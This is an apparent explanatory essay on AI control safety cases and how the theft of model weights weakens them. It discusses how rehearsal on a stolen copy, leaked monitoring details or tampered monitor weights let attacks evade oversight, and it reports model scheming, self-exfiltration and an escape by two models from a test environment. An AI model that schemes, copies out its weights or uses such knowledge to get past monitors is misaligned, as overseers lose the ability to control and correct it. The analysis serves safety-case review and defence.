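# Weight security in AI control safety cases: what the argument assumes and what to do when the weights are stolen

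## Background: control safety cases, model weights and security levels

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. The British defence definition ties the argument to one application in one operating environment, so a developer that changes the environment has to make a new argument.

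AI researchers began to take up the idea seriously in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave it a numerical form, in which the developer argues that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use, the deployment window, stays below an acceptable threshold. Their example threshold is 0.1%. They define a catastrophe as devastation above a severity that the developer states beforehand, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. When the window ends, someone has to reassess the systems.

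Safety engineers have complained about this borrowing. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely on tests at the moment of release, whereas a traditional case follows a system from design to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence. The complaint is somewhat unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who want auditors to keep checking a case after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. Still, the weakness is real, because a security failure months after release can undo an argument that everyone accepted at the start.

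### Inability, control and alignment

There are several ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues explain them with a robber and a diamond. Perhaps the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever it lies. That is an inability argument: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Perhaps the robber is able enough but sits in jail. That is a control argument, and it depends on the jail as much as on the robber. Or the robber is free and able and simply does not steal, which corresponds to an argument from trustworthiness, or alignment: the model behaves as its developer intends even when it has the chance to do otherwise. (They add a fourth kind, deference, in which humans rely on the word of a credible AI adviser.)

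Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, put the same distinctions into a product of probabilities. Scheming, in their usage, means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. The risk from it is then

P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

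An alignment argument lowers the second factor. An inability argument lowers the first, or else the third, by showing that the model could do no serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it. A control argument also lowers the third factor, but it relies on control measures, which are the monitoring, access limits, reviews and human checks that the developer applies to the copies it runs. In a pure control argument, the developer claims nothing about the first two factors and can set both to one.

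A control argument is useful because it doesn't require the model to be weak or well-behaved. Inability arguments stop working as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expected that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities that an inability argument has to rule out. Alignment arguments lack an agreed method, and Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that no safety case could rest mainly on one.

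### A coding agent under monitoring

A hypothetical developer uses its most capable model as a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software for hours with little supervision. The agent works on the developer's own systems and can read the internal code repositories and staff messages, but it does not have unrestricted internet access. A second, weaker model reads everything the agent produces and scores how suspicious it is. Employees review the highest-scoring outputs. If they confirm an attack, they shut the agent down immediately and review its earlier work. The agent's weights are stored on servers that the developer runs.

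In its safety case, the developer claims that this deployment has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. This is a deployment claim, meaning a claim about the copies the developer itself runs. The set-up resembles one that Balesni and colleagues worked through, in which an agent inside an AI company prepares training data for other models and the safety case covers one year of use.

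### The steps of a control argument

The developer starts by assuming that the coding agent is looking for a way to cause a catastrophe and will take the best one it can find. The developer need not believe this, but assumes it so that it doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's goals, which nobody can yet inspect reliably. In the example, a weaker model monitors the agent. The assumption doesn't extend to this monitor, so the developer must show separately that it can trust it. Balesni and colleagues would do so by testing whether the monitor is capable of scheming at all, which means the control argument would include a small inability argument.

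The next step is to list routes to harm. For an agent inside an AI company, Balesni and colleagues name routes such as switching off its own control measures, corrupting the training data of a successor model and sabotaging safety research. No procedure guarantees a complete list. Clymer and colleagues accept this and ask only that the people drawing up the list be about as good at finding strategies as the AI system and its users.

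Those people are the red team, and in the third step they attack. Balesni and colleagues describe a contest with a judge. The blue team proposes control measures. The red team takes the part of the scheming model, which it may instruct and retrain for the purpose, and tries to get a harmful action past them. Whenever it succeeds, the blue team has to revise the measures. The contest ends when the red team has no further attack that the judge considers fair and serious. In their worked example, whose figures are invented, two sets of measures fail before a third one holds up. Under the third set, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks that the monitoring flags. The share that gets past both is

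1% + (99% × 0.5%) = 1.495%.

Half of those attacks fail through the agent's own mistakes, so an attack has about a 0.75% chance of succeeding. The judge in the example accepts this risk for the one route under test. The coding agent's developer has promised a limit of 0.1% for all routes together. If its agent also failed at half of the attacks that got through, the developer could keep that promise only if monitoring and review missed no more than about 0.2% of all attacks.

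A red team's failure to defeat the measures proves little if the model is better at defeating them than the red team is. Humans may have the edge for now because they can try again after a failed attack, know the company's security procedures, and can use other AI systems as assistants. Balesni and colleagues argue that these advantages make the claim plausible, but they know of no reliable way to demonstrate it. Clymer and colleagues doubt that humans will keep the edge over systems whose work they can no longer check.

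In the last step, the developer extrapolates from the test to a year of real use, which requires many assumptions. The test conditions must resemble the real ones, the agent must not become much more capable during the year, and the reviewers must stay alert through months in which nothing happens. The control measures must also apply to every running copy of the model, so the argument depends on the security of the weights.

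The low risk in the worked example depends heavily on the shutdown rule. An agent whose attack fails unnoticed can try again, but this raises its chance of eventual success only from 0.748% to 0.753%, because an attempt is almost always detected soon, which ends the deployment. Without the shutdown rule, a hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.748% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 53% of the time.

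In 2025, researchers linked to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, published a sketch of a control safety case. Feakins and colleagues say the sketch builds on Clymer's framework.

### Model weights

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until a model does its tasks well. They hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

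*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a huge body of data and unpublished techniques. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights file.

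The file thus contains the model's whole capability but none of the safeguards around it. In the coding agent's case, the monitor is a separate model on the developer's servers, the access limits are part of the developer's network, and the reviewers are its employees. None of these safeguards apply to a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

Some safeguards remain in stolen weights, because training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves. But whoever holds the weights can change them again. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could strip out such safeguards and widely redistribute an unconstrained version. Something similar already happens with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a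 cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the usual safeguards on these models "effectively meaningless". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose much the same risks as open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

Weights are a discrete digital object, which helps the defender because a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are also large. Those of leading models ran to terabytes when RAND studied them, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than an engineer passing on an idea from memory.

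### How weights leave a developer

Theft means any unauthorised copying of the weights by people, whether or not they work for the developer. Outsiders range from hobbyists to intelligence services and must first gain access. Insiders are employees, contractors and others to whom the developer has already given access. The two groups are not always distinct, because an outsider can bribe an employee or get an accomplice hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

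Self-exfiltration occurs when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The threats that Balesni and colleagues consider include an agent that moves its weights to servers it controls. This differs from an agent breaking out of its enclosure without copying out its weights. *Autonomous Threat*, by Conger, describes an escape in July 2026, when two OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

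Model weights can leak by accident, for example when somebody misconfigures a server or forgets a copy on a machine with weaker protection. Such a leak can be as final as a theft, since nobody can recall a file once strangers have downloaded it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

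The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of model weights on the public record as of December 2025. In autumn 2026, Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* still described few known cases. It contrasted them with the many complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Distillation can transfer a good deal of capability, but it produces a different model with different weights, so it does not count as weight theft here. The small number of known thefts offers little reassurance, because RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

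### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field rate a developer's weight security on a scale from the same 2024 RAND report. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and the strongest attacker that a developer is likely to stop determines the developer's level.

| Level | What the developer can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
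| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
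| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has every protection from SL1 and SL2. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer that meets only SL2 has therefore not shown that it can stop its own staff from stealing the weights. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in the attacker's effort. An SL4 attacker can mount more than a hundred such operations a year, whereas SL5 concerns the few targets on which a leading state will spend whatever it takes. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

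RAND is also more cautious about the higher levels. It says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers. For SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it thought no one could reach that level. The scale rests on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A level is thus an informed judgement about which attackers a set of precautions will stop, and that judgement is less certain for stronger attackers. Newer documents may call the levels WSL1 to WSL5, the name that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to distinguish this scale from their own scale for algorithmic know-how.

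All five definitions describe human attackers and their institutions. Balesni and colleagues also discuss AI insiders, and a coding agent that can read the internal repositories surely qualifies as one. Some precautions against human insiders will also hinder such an agent, such as software that lets users query the weights but not copy them. But a developer cannot infer its protection against self-exfiltration from its RAND level, so it has to argue for that separately.

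## Finding where the argument depends on secure weights

In Clymer and colleagues' template for control arguments, the developer must first have secured the model's weights and used control measures to place some set of restrictions on the model. All of the red team's work comes after that. Clymer and colleagues explain that the developer has to protect the weights from theft because irresponsible actors could otherwise run the model without the control measures.

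Balesni and colleagues write that a control argument assumes the control measures are in use at all times. A major way this assumption could fail is if somebody steals the weights or they become public, since the model could then run elsewhere without sufficient measures. Their assumption is broader than that of Clymer and colleagues because it covers tampering as well as theft, and also the key insights that others would need to rebuild the system. The assumption could therefore fail even if a developer guarded its weights file perfectly, because a rival who learned its methods could build a similar model without the monitoring.

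This wider version makes it unclear what the developer is claiming. A deployment claim covers only the copies that the developer runs, and a rival's rebuilt model is not a copy of the coding agent. If the rebuilt model can undermine the safety case, the developer must be making a whole-model claim, that the model's existence does not add unacceptable risk, whoever runs it. The definition of a catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues use also extends beyond the copies the developer runs. They count a catastrophe against the developer if it would have been unlikely without AI systems that belong to the deployment or "originate from" it. A stolen copy originates from the deployment, so a developer that borrows this definition has made a promise about stolen copies, perhaps without noticing.

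Both groups also make secure weights a condition of alignment arguments, and Clymer and colleagues raise the requirement even for inability arguments. A developer might release a model that is harmless with today's supporting software and plan to withdraw it if better software makes it dangerous, but the developer can withdraw only the copies it holds.

A safety case may state the assumption in a single line, such as "the weights are secure". That line covers five conditions, and it helps to examine them separately because they support different steps of the control argument.

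### Every running copy is under the control measures

The developer's estimate of how often an attack gets past monitoring and review does not apply to a copy of the model on a thief's servers, and the developer cannot shut that copy down after a failed attack. The extrapolation from the tests to a year of real use therefore fails if the weights are not secure.

Researchers who study how states could check each other's AI development have found the same requirement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring the use of a model is difficult because it has to cover all running instances. It proposes keeping the weights in a few known data centres, with security that protects against even insiders and that another party can verify. A thief cannot be relied on to install comparable measures because, as the *International AI Safety Report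 2026* points out, thieves do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push AI companies towards safe deployment.

The condition can also fail without a theft, because a developer's own staff may run copies outside the monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists an incident in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents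 with weaker safeguards. A control argument needs monitoring to cover all internal use, or else a separate argument about the use it doesn't cover.

### Attackers cannot study the model offline

The red team has an advantage over the agent partly because it can try again after a failed attack. Someone with a stolen copy can do the same, running the model as often as they like, retraining it and learning how it reacts, without the developer seeing their failed attempts. What they learn may help them against the copies still running inside the company. The comparison between the red team and the attacker then no longer holds, so the red-team step of the argument fails.

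Clymer and colleagues give a formula that shows the size of the problem. Suppose the developer withdraws its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempt. The chance that an attempt succeeds before then is

P(success) / (P(caught) + P(success)).

The formula treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that they are not, because a model whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn something about the control measures. They propose giving the model a conservative number of failed practice attempts before the red team measures its success rate. It is hard to say what number would be conservative for an attacker with a private copy of the model.

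In the worked example by Balesni and colleagues, about 1.5% of attacks got past monitoring and review. Suppose that practice raises this share to 20% and that half of those attacks still fail through the agent's own mistakes. The chance of success before capture becomes 10% / (80% + 10%), or about 11%, compared with 0.75% before. The 20% is an invented figure. Still, the shutdown rule is of little use against an attacker who has already made the mistakes somewhere else. (For a full rehearsal, the thief would also have to steal the monitor or guess how it works.)

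Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, contains a calculation with the same weak point. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily for its own coding and released only to selected customers. Anthropic expects that a model which attacked at all would usually attack more than once, which gives the monitors several chances. Say the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, independently of the others. The best value of p for a model that wants to attack exactly once is 1/n. Even then, the chance of exactly one attack is

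(1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

which is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as their number grows. In all other cases the model attacks either never or at least twice. The arithmetic is right, but it describes a model that decides afresh each time. An attacker who has rehearsed on a stolen copy can choose one moment and prepare for it.

### Details of the oversight stay unknown

The red team also knows things that the agent does not, such as the company's security procedures. To preserve this advantage during deployment, Balesni and colleagues recommend that developers keep the details of control measures secret and prevent running copies from accumulating and sharing what they learn about these measures. Secrecy supports both the red-team step and the extrapolation to a year of use, since measures that work at first may fail later if the agent has found out about them.

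A thief who takes the weights doesn't automatically get these details, but an intruder who reaches the weights may well have read the documentation too. A model can also learn about its own oversight from its training data, in which case the weights contain that knowledge. Anthropic left a detailed description of its monitoring's weaknesses out of the public version of its April report, partly to keep it out of future training data.

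In the same report, Anthropic admits that its safeguards against misaligned behaviour, mainly automated monitors that review the agents' work after the fact, rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Cryptographers have argued against this since the nineteenth century, holding that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Anthropic was concerned about data poisoning, in which a competent human adversary, or an earlier Claude model with the relevant information, could plant detailed instructions in the training data. Mythos Preview might then be better at getting past the monitoring than a model that had become misaligned in some other way. Anthropic considered such an attempt very unlikely, but a thief with the same information would have much the same advantage.

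One exercise suggests how much the information helps an attacker. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. The first version of the main monitor largely withstood five out of ten medium-effort strategies, and a later version did somewhat better. Both versions caught about 0% of attacks that used the best human strategy. A model given varying amounts of information about that strategy also generated attacks, and the monitor held up in 14 of 15 groups. So in the spring of 2026, a skilled person with time to experiment could reliably exploit the weakness, but a model given a description of it could not.

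Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could not develop attacks from the known weaknesses in the monitoring because the model does not know about them and has no feedback to iterate against. A thief could supply both the knowledge and the feedback. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, it did not name them. According to the passages Mowshowitz condenses from the August report, gaps remained and newer models had not named them either. He would prefer a monitor that checks every kind of output with some small random probability, so that no area is predictably safe for a misaligned model. This would reduce the dependence on secrecy, but it would not help with copies outside the company.

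### No outside copy exchanges information with the monitored ones

Most of a control argument concerns one agent and its monitor. Clymer and colleagues add a step for the risk that AI systems cause harm together, which they consider much harder to assess. Among other things, the developer monitors communication between the systems and estimates how likely it is that a large number of illicit messages would go undetected. That estimate covers only the systems in the deployment, so it excludes a stolen copy, whose side of an exchange the developer cannot see. Unless the weights are secure, the list of routes to harm is incomplete, because it leaves out every route that involves a participant outside the company.

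Anthropic came close to discussing this in April, when it argued that complex plans were unlikely to spread to many running copies of Mythos Preview without anyone noticing, because the channels available inside the company carry text that monitors or employees read. It conceded that channels outside the company get less monitoring, and that unmonitored planning there might produce ways around Anthropic's internal measures. It rated this risk as low because Mythos Preview was not very widely deployed and such planning seemed beyond the model's usual competence. A theft would undermine the first reason, since a thief can run as many copies as their hardware allows. The second reason may not hold for a more capable model.

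A reviewer can notice that a safety case leaves out such an exchange without knowing how the exchange might work. The coding agent has no unrestricted internet access, which limits its contact with the outside world but doesn't rule it out. The developer's safety case has a gap unless it includes an argument about the contact that remains.

### Nobody has altered the weights

An intruder may copy the weights or change them without doing both, so evidence that nobody has stolen a copy does not show that the original weights are unchanged.

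The developer already assumes that the coding agent is looking for a way to cause a catastrophe, so altering its weights to give it worse goals would not affect the argument. Giving it new knowledge or skills would, because the red team tested a model that lacked them. The argument is more sensitive to changes in the monitor, because the tests that showed it was incapable of scheming apply only to the weights that were tested. If somebody has altered the monitor since then, the developer no longer has grounds to trust it, and the first step of the argument fails.

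A developer can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the running weights with one taken when they were tested. This would reveal later changes to the file, but not an alteration made during training, before there was a finished file to test.

Anthropic's August report considers that possibility under the name "engineered misalignment", meaning misalignment that a human or an AI system has caused on purpose. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company rates the risk as low because an attacker would find it difficult to engineer the misalignment, evade the monitoring and also succeed, and because few people would have a motive to try. The post describes this reasoning as unsatisfying. Mowshowitz also has doubts about the argument on motives, since someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and end up causing much greater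 harm.

According to the LessWrong post, the most important claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. Many of the other claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little misbehaviour. This inference is weakest for a model that someone has deliberately given knowledge of the monitoring.

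### The negation test

A reviewer can look for these dependencies without knowing anything about the developer's security. The reviewer replaces the assumption "only we hold the weights" with "somebody else holds them too" and rereads every claim in the safety case. Some claims become false, while others stay true but lose their supporting evidence. The second kind is easier to miss. The table applies this test to claims that the coding agent's developer might make.

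| Claim in the safety case | After the negation | Condition behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads everything the agent produces | False for the thief's copies | Every running copy is under the control measures |
| A confirmed attack ends the deployment | True only of the developer's copies | Every running copy is under the control measures |
| The red team found no further serious attack | Still true, but a thief may practise for longer than the red team did | Attackers cannot study the model offline |
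| The agent does not know how the monitoring works | Uncertain, since the intruder may have taken the documentation too | Details of the oversight stay unknown |
| AI systems cannot coordinate without someone noticing | Unsupported if one of them is outside the company | No outside copy exchanges information with the monitored ones |
| The monitor is the same model that passed the tests | Uncertain until the developer has checked the file | Nobody has altered the weights |

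The reviewer should repeat the exercise with "other people know how our oversight works" and with "somebody has changed the weights", because either can be true while the developer is still the only one who holds the weights. All three checks are also worth doing for the monitor's weights, which a safety case may mention only in passing.

In a safety case, "the model" can mean the weights file or the copies in use. "The model has no unrestricted internet access" can be true of every copy the developer runs, but it makes no sense as a statement about the file, because anyone who has the file can connect it to whatever they like. Replacing "the model" with "the copies we run" often exposes the assumption that the weights are secure. The top-level claim can hide the same assumption. "This model has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year" requires secure weights, but the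 same claim about the developer's own copies may not, depending on which guarantees survive a theft.

### Stating the assumption and supporting it

The early literature openly states the assumption that the weights are secure. Clymer and colleagues put it at the head of their template, and Balesni and colleagues give it a section of its own. But Balesni and colleagues concentrate on evidence from tests of AI systems and leave verifying weight security to a more comprehensive safety case. They refer the reader to RAND for guidance on securing the weights.

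In the sample safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer makes a containment claim, which is that all weights will remain on its servers. They divide this into smaller claims, one of which is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. This smaller claim depends only on the outsiders' abilities and the developer's security, so they suggest that independent auditors test the security by attacking it. If the coding agent gave a thief meaningful help, the theft would fall outside this claim, and the developer would have to address it in the claims about the agent's behaviour.

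A developer that states the assumption that its weights are secure, but doesn't support it, can understate its risk. Clymer and colleagues allow developers to attach a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall risk. Suppose that control measures limit the risk from the developer's own copies to 0.1% a year, that the chance of theft in that year is 5%, and that a theft has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Theft then adds 5% × 2% = 0.1%, which brings the total to about 0.2%, twice the limit that the coding agent's developer has promised. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. But a developer that reports 0.1% for the whole model based only on its control measures is in effect assuming that the chance of theft, or of harm from it, is zero.

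The assumption that the weights are secure may well appear somewhere in the safety case, but it is fair to call it hidden if a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell that the figure depends on it. Better evidence may become available: *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware which keeps custody of the weights could help outsiders verify a developer's commitments about deployment and access, though it would not be a complete solution. Until then, the developer can at least print the condition next to the figure and name the attackers against whom it has evidence of security. Anthropic addressed which attackers its weight security covers in April, when it put nation-states and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Its argument that Mythos Preview lacks knowledge and feedback does not exclude those attackers, although they are the best placed to supply both.

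## Deciding which guarantees survive theft

If an intelligence service copies the coding agent's weights, the developer's monitor still reads everything that the developer's own agent produces, and employees can still shut that agent down. In the LessWrong post *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, Dan Braun argues that these safeguards may be worth very little while another copy runs elsewhere. People in AI safety often told Braun, an interpretability researcher, that securing models was important but did not really affect their own work. He used control as an example to show that it did.

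### Braun's argument

Control researchers prepare for models that deliberately work against their developers. Braun expects such models to be generally capable and able to do significant harm unless somebody takes countermeasures. A developer can also write a control safety case for a model that it doesn't believe is scheming. Such models are normally dangerous too, whatever their goals, because a developer that could show its model to be harmless would make an inability argument instead.

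Braun then predicts that leading cyber-capable institutions, the attackers at the top of RAND's scale, would spend a great deal of money and political capital to steal such a model or enough insights to rebuild it. This is less certain. Braun himself wants forecasts of how much interest particular models will attract, but he expects them to be speculative. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written notes, Banerjee gives several reasons why a theft might not pay. The weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model. A thief who sold public access would struggle to match the developer's prices. And if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen one adds little. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If it made research five times as fast, a country that had fallen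 behind could overtake the others much more easily. A developer's best internal coding agent comes close to this description, so Braun's prediction is more plausible for the model in the example than for most others.

Braun also thinks developers are not on track to stop high-priority operations by these institutions in the coming years. Later evidence supports him. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, complained that Anthropic had lowered its security requirements about a week before it announced the protections meant to meet them. Anthropic no longer required protection against employees who tried to steal the weights if they had any access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was less sure. In April 2026, Anthropic still treated nation-states as out of scope.

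Braun's remaining premise is that once somebody has stolen the weights or the insights, work on control will not prevent "these models" from causing significant harm. This is true of the thief's copies but much less obvious for the developer's, and the premise does not distinguish between them.

From all this Braun infers that control will be useful in the coming years only under one or more of five conditions:

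- Scheming models turn out not to be capable or dangerous enough to become a top target.
- Only developers that can stop top-priority operations build scheming models, which rules out today's developers for at least several years.
- Control does not help directly for now, but research on it prepares the field for a time when developers have much better security.
- The stolen copy does significant harm, but the total is still smaller than if the copies under control had broken out too. (Braun considers this much weaker for models that could threaten humanity's existence.)
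- The thieves apply strong enough control measures of their own and do not misuse the model.

Most of these conditions do little to help someone writing a safety case. The coding agent's developer needs evidence about one model over one year, so it cannot rely on the security that some future developer may have. It also cannot show in advance how an unknown thief will behave. But it can examine whether keeping its own copies under control reduces the total harm.

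### What the replies change

Readers commenting on *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?* thought Braun's argument was too narrow in one respect and too broad in another.

It is too narrow because the problem is not limited to control. Braun credits this point to two readers, Zach and Ryan (evidently Greenblatt). Greenblatt writes that the argument applies to any safety method with an "operating tax", an ongoing burden in money, speed or effort while the developer uses the model. Monitoring a model by looking at its internals carries such a tax too, and a thief can skip the monitoring. Greenblatt adds that poor security makes any large tax harder to sustain, so the original developer would need either substantial coordination with others or aggressive action by the US government. He thinks security may well matter more than technical safety research done in advance,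 though it is probably harder to make progress on.

Another reader went further and argued that a stolen model is dangerous even if its developer has aligned it and the safety methods take little effort. The theft might immediately lead to a war fought with AI, or competition might force the developer to build more powerful models that are less likely to be aligned. Replacing the control argument with an alignment argument therefore would not solve the problem for the coding agent's developer.

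Braun's argument is too sweeping about the developer's own copies. Greenblatt writes that even if anyone could download a misaligned model, the developer might still want to use its own copies for work such as security or safety research, and would need to know that the model had not sabotaged that work. The developer would also want to stop those copies from gaining power inside the company. Its copies can do damage there whether or not the weights have been stolen, and its control measures can still limit that damage.

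Greenblatt also sees value in delaying further spread. In his example, China steals the model and uses it heavily. The developer's side and China then agree to slow down, and both take enough precautions to keep the model from escaping. China need not be good at control in any other respect. Researchers use the extra time, and a great deal of AI labour, to find a cheaper and more robust way to align models or to make the case for stronger coordination. He adds that control might provide enough time even without this, if it costs little and AI progress is slow enough for the work to be done before adversaries can train much more powerful models.

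The agreement with China is the most speculative part of the reply, because the two governments would have to reach it, and find a way to verify it, shortly after one had stolen from a company in the other's territory. But the more modest point, that a model in two places is less dangerous than a model in fifty, holds even without an agreement.

Nobody in the thread found a way to make control work on the thief's copy. A commenter called robo suggested training models to produce nothing useful without approval from a supervising model. Another reader objected that a thief who stole the weights would also steal whatever unlocks the model. The thread then moved to a looser proposal, which was to build AI systems out of parts that depend on each other, so that the system is hard to run at full strength without its safety parts. That might slow a thief down, but a developer could not base a safety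 case on it today.

### The deployment claim

Braun and his critics can both be right if they are talking about different claims. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* recommends that developers argue for two claims separately. The first, a deployment claim, is that the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe while the developer's safety measures are in place. The second is that no rogue deployment will begin while they are in place. A rogue deployment is any use of a model without those measures, for example in a thief's data centre. The second claim resembles a containment claim but is broader, because it also covers unmonitored copies inside the company. A theft immediately refutes the second claim but gives no direct evidence about the monitored copies.

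The coding agent's deployment claim can therefore still be true after a theft, but the developer has lost part of its evidence for the claim because several of the conditions behind a control argument no longer hold. The developer can find out how much it has lost by sorting its control measures by what an attacker must not know for them to work. Some measures work equally well against an attacker who knows all about them. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to alter the next model's training data, practising on a stolen copy will not give it that permission. Other measures have a success rate that the developer measured against a red team with limited time and knowledge, such as the share of attacks that the monitor flags or reviewers recognise. After a theft, the developer should treat those rates as unknown.

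Redwood Research gives one reason for some optimism about monitored copies. Unless an AI system is far more creative and intelligent than humans, it should need many actions to cause a catastrophe, and safety measures could catch it at each one. This remains true of the developer's own copies after a theft, but it is less reassuring if somebody has already worked out elsewhere which actions the monitor will miss.

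A rough calculation shows how little room the developer has. With the invented figures from the earlier example, an attacker who had rehearsed on a stolen copy succeeded about 11% of the time before anyone caught the attack. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the thief makes any such attempt during the year. This adds

1% × 11% = 0.11%

to the risk, which is more than the 0.1% that the developer promised for all routes together. It could keep its promise only by showing that the thief is very unlikely to try or that the measures hold against a rehearsed attack. The thief's intentions are mostly out of its sight, so it will usually have to test the measures.

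To support a new deployment claim after the theft, the developer needs a new red-team exercise in which the red team has everything the thief may have, including the weights, plenty of time and the documentation of the oversight, unless the developer can show that the intruder never reached that documentation. The developer also has to confirm that nobody has altered the agent or its monitor, and to argue separately about any contact between its agent and the stolen copy. The measures may fail, as Anthropic's monitoring did against the best human strategy. If they pass, the new claim is better supported than the old one in one respect, because it no longer depends on secrecy.

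The list of harms in the claim also changes. Before the theft, the developer may have treated the agent's escape as the main harm to prevent. Afterwards, preventing sabotage of security and safety work becomes a higher priority, because the developer needs that work to cope with the theft. Whether to keep the agent running while the developer collects the new evidence is a separate decision.

### The containment claim

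The containment claim is false as soon as one copy of the model has left the developer's systems. The developer can then only replace it with a narrower claim, for instance that no more copies of this model, and no copies of the next one, will leave.

The narrower claim is still worth defending, because the risk grows with the number of people who hold the model. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

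1 − (1 − 0.02)^n,

which is 2% for one holder, about 10% for five and about 64% for fifty. Real holders are neither alike nor independent, so the figures are only illustrative. They do show why Greenblatt considers theft by several actors especially bad, and why a developer that has lost one copy should not conclude that security no longer matters. The same reasoning supports Braun's condition about the total harm, because a copy that broke out of the developer's own systems would add another uncontrolled copy to the thief's.

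After a theft, the developer still has good reason to guard against unmonitored copies inside the company. Redwood Research points out that a developer can reliably, though expensively, shut down a rogue deployment in its own data centre, because it knows where the data centre is. It can't do the same to a copy on a thief's machines.

The developer needs new evidence for the narrower claim too, because its security has just failed. Imagine that it had thought its security was probably strong (80%), with a 5% chance of theft in a year, but possibly weak (20%), with a 50% chance of theft. Overall, it expected a 14% chance of theft. Once a theft has happened, the probability that the security is weak becomes

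(20% × 50%) / (20% × 50% + 80% × 5%) ≈ 71%,

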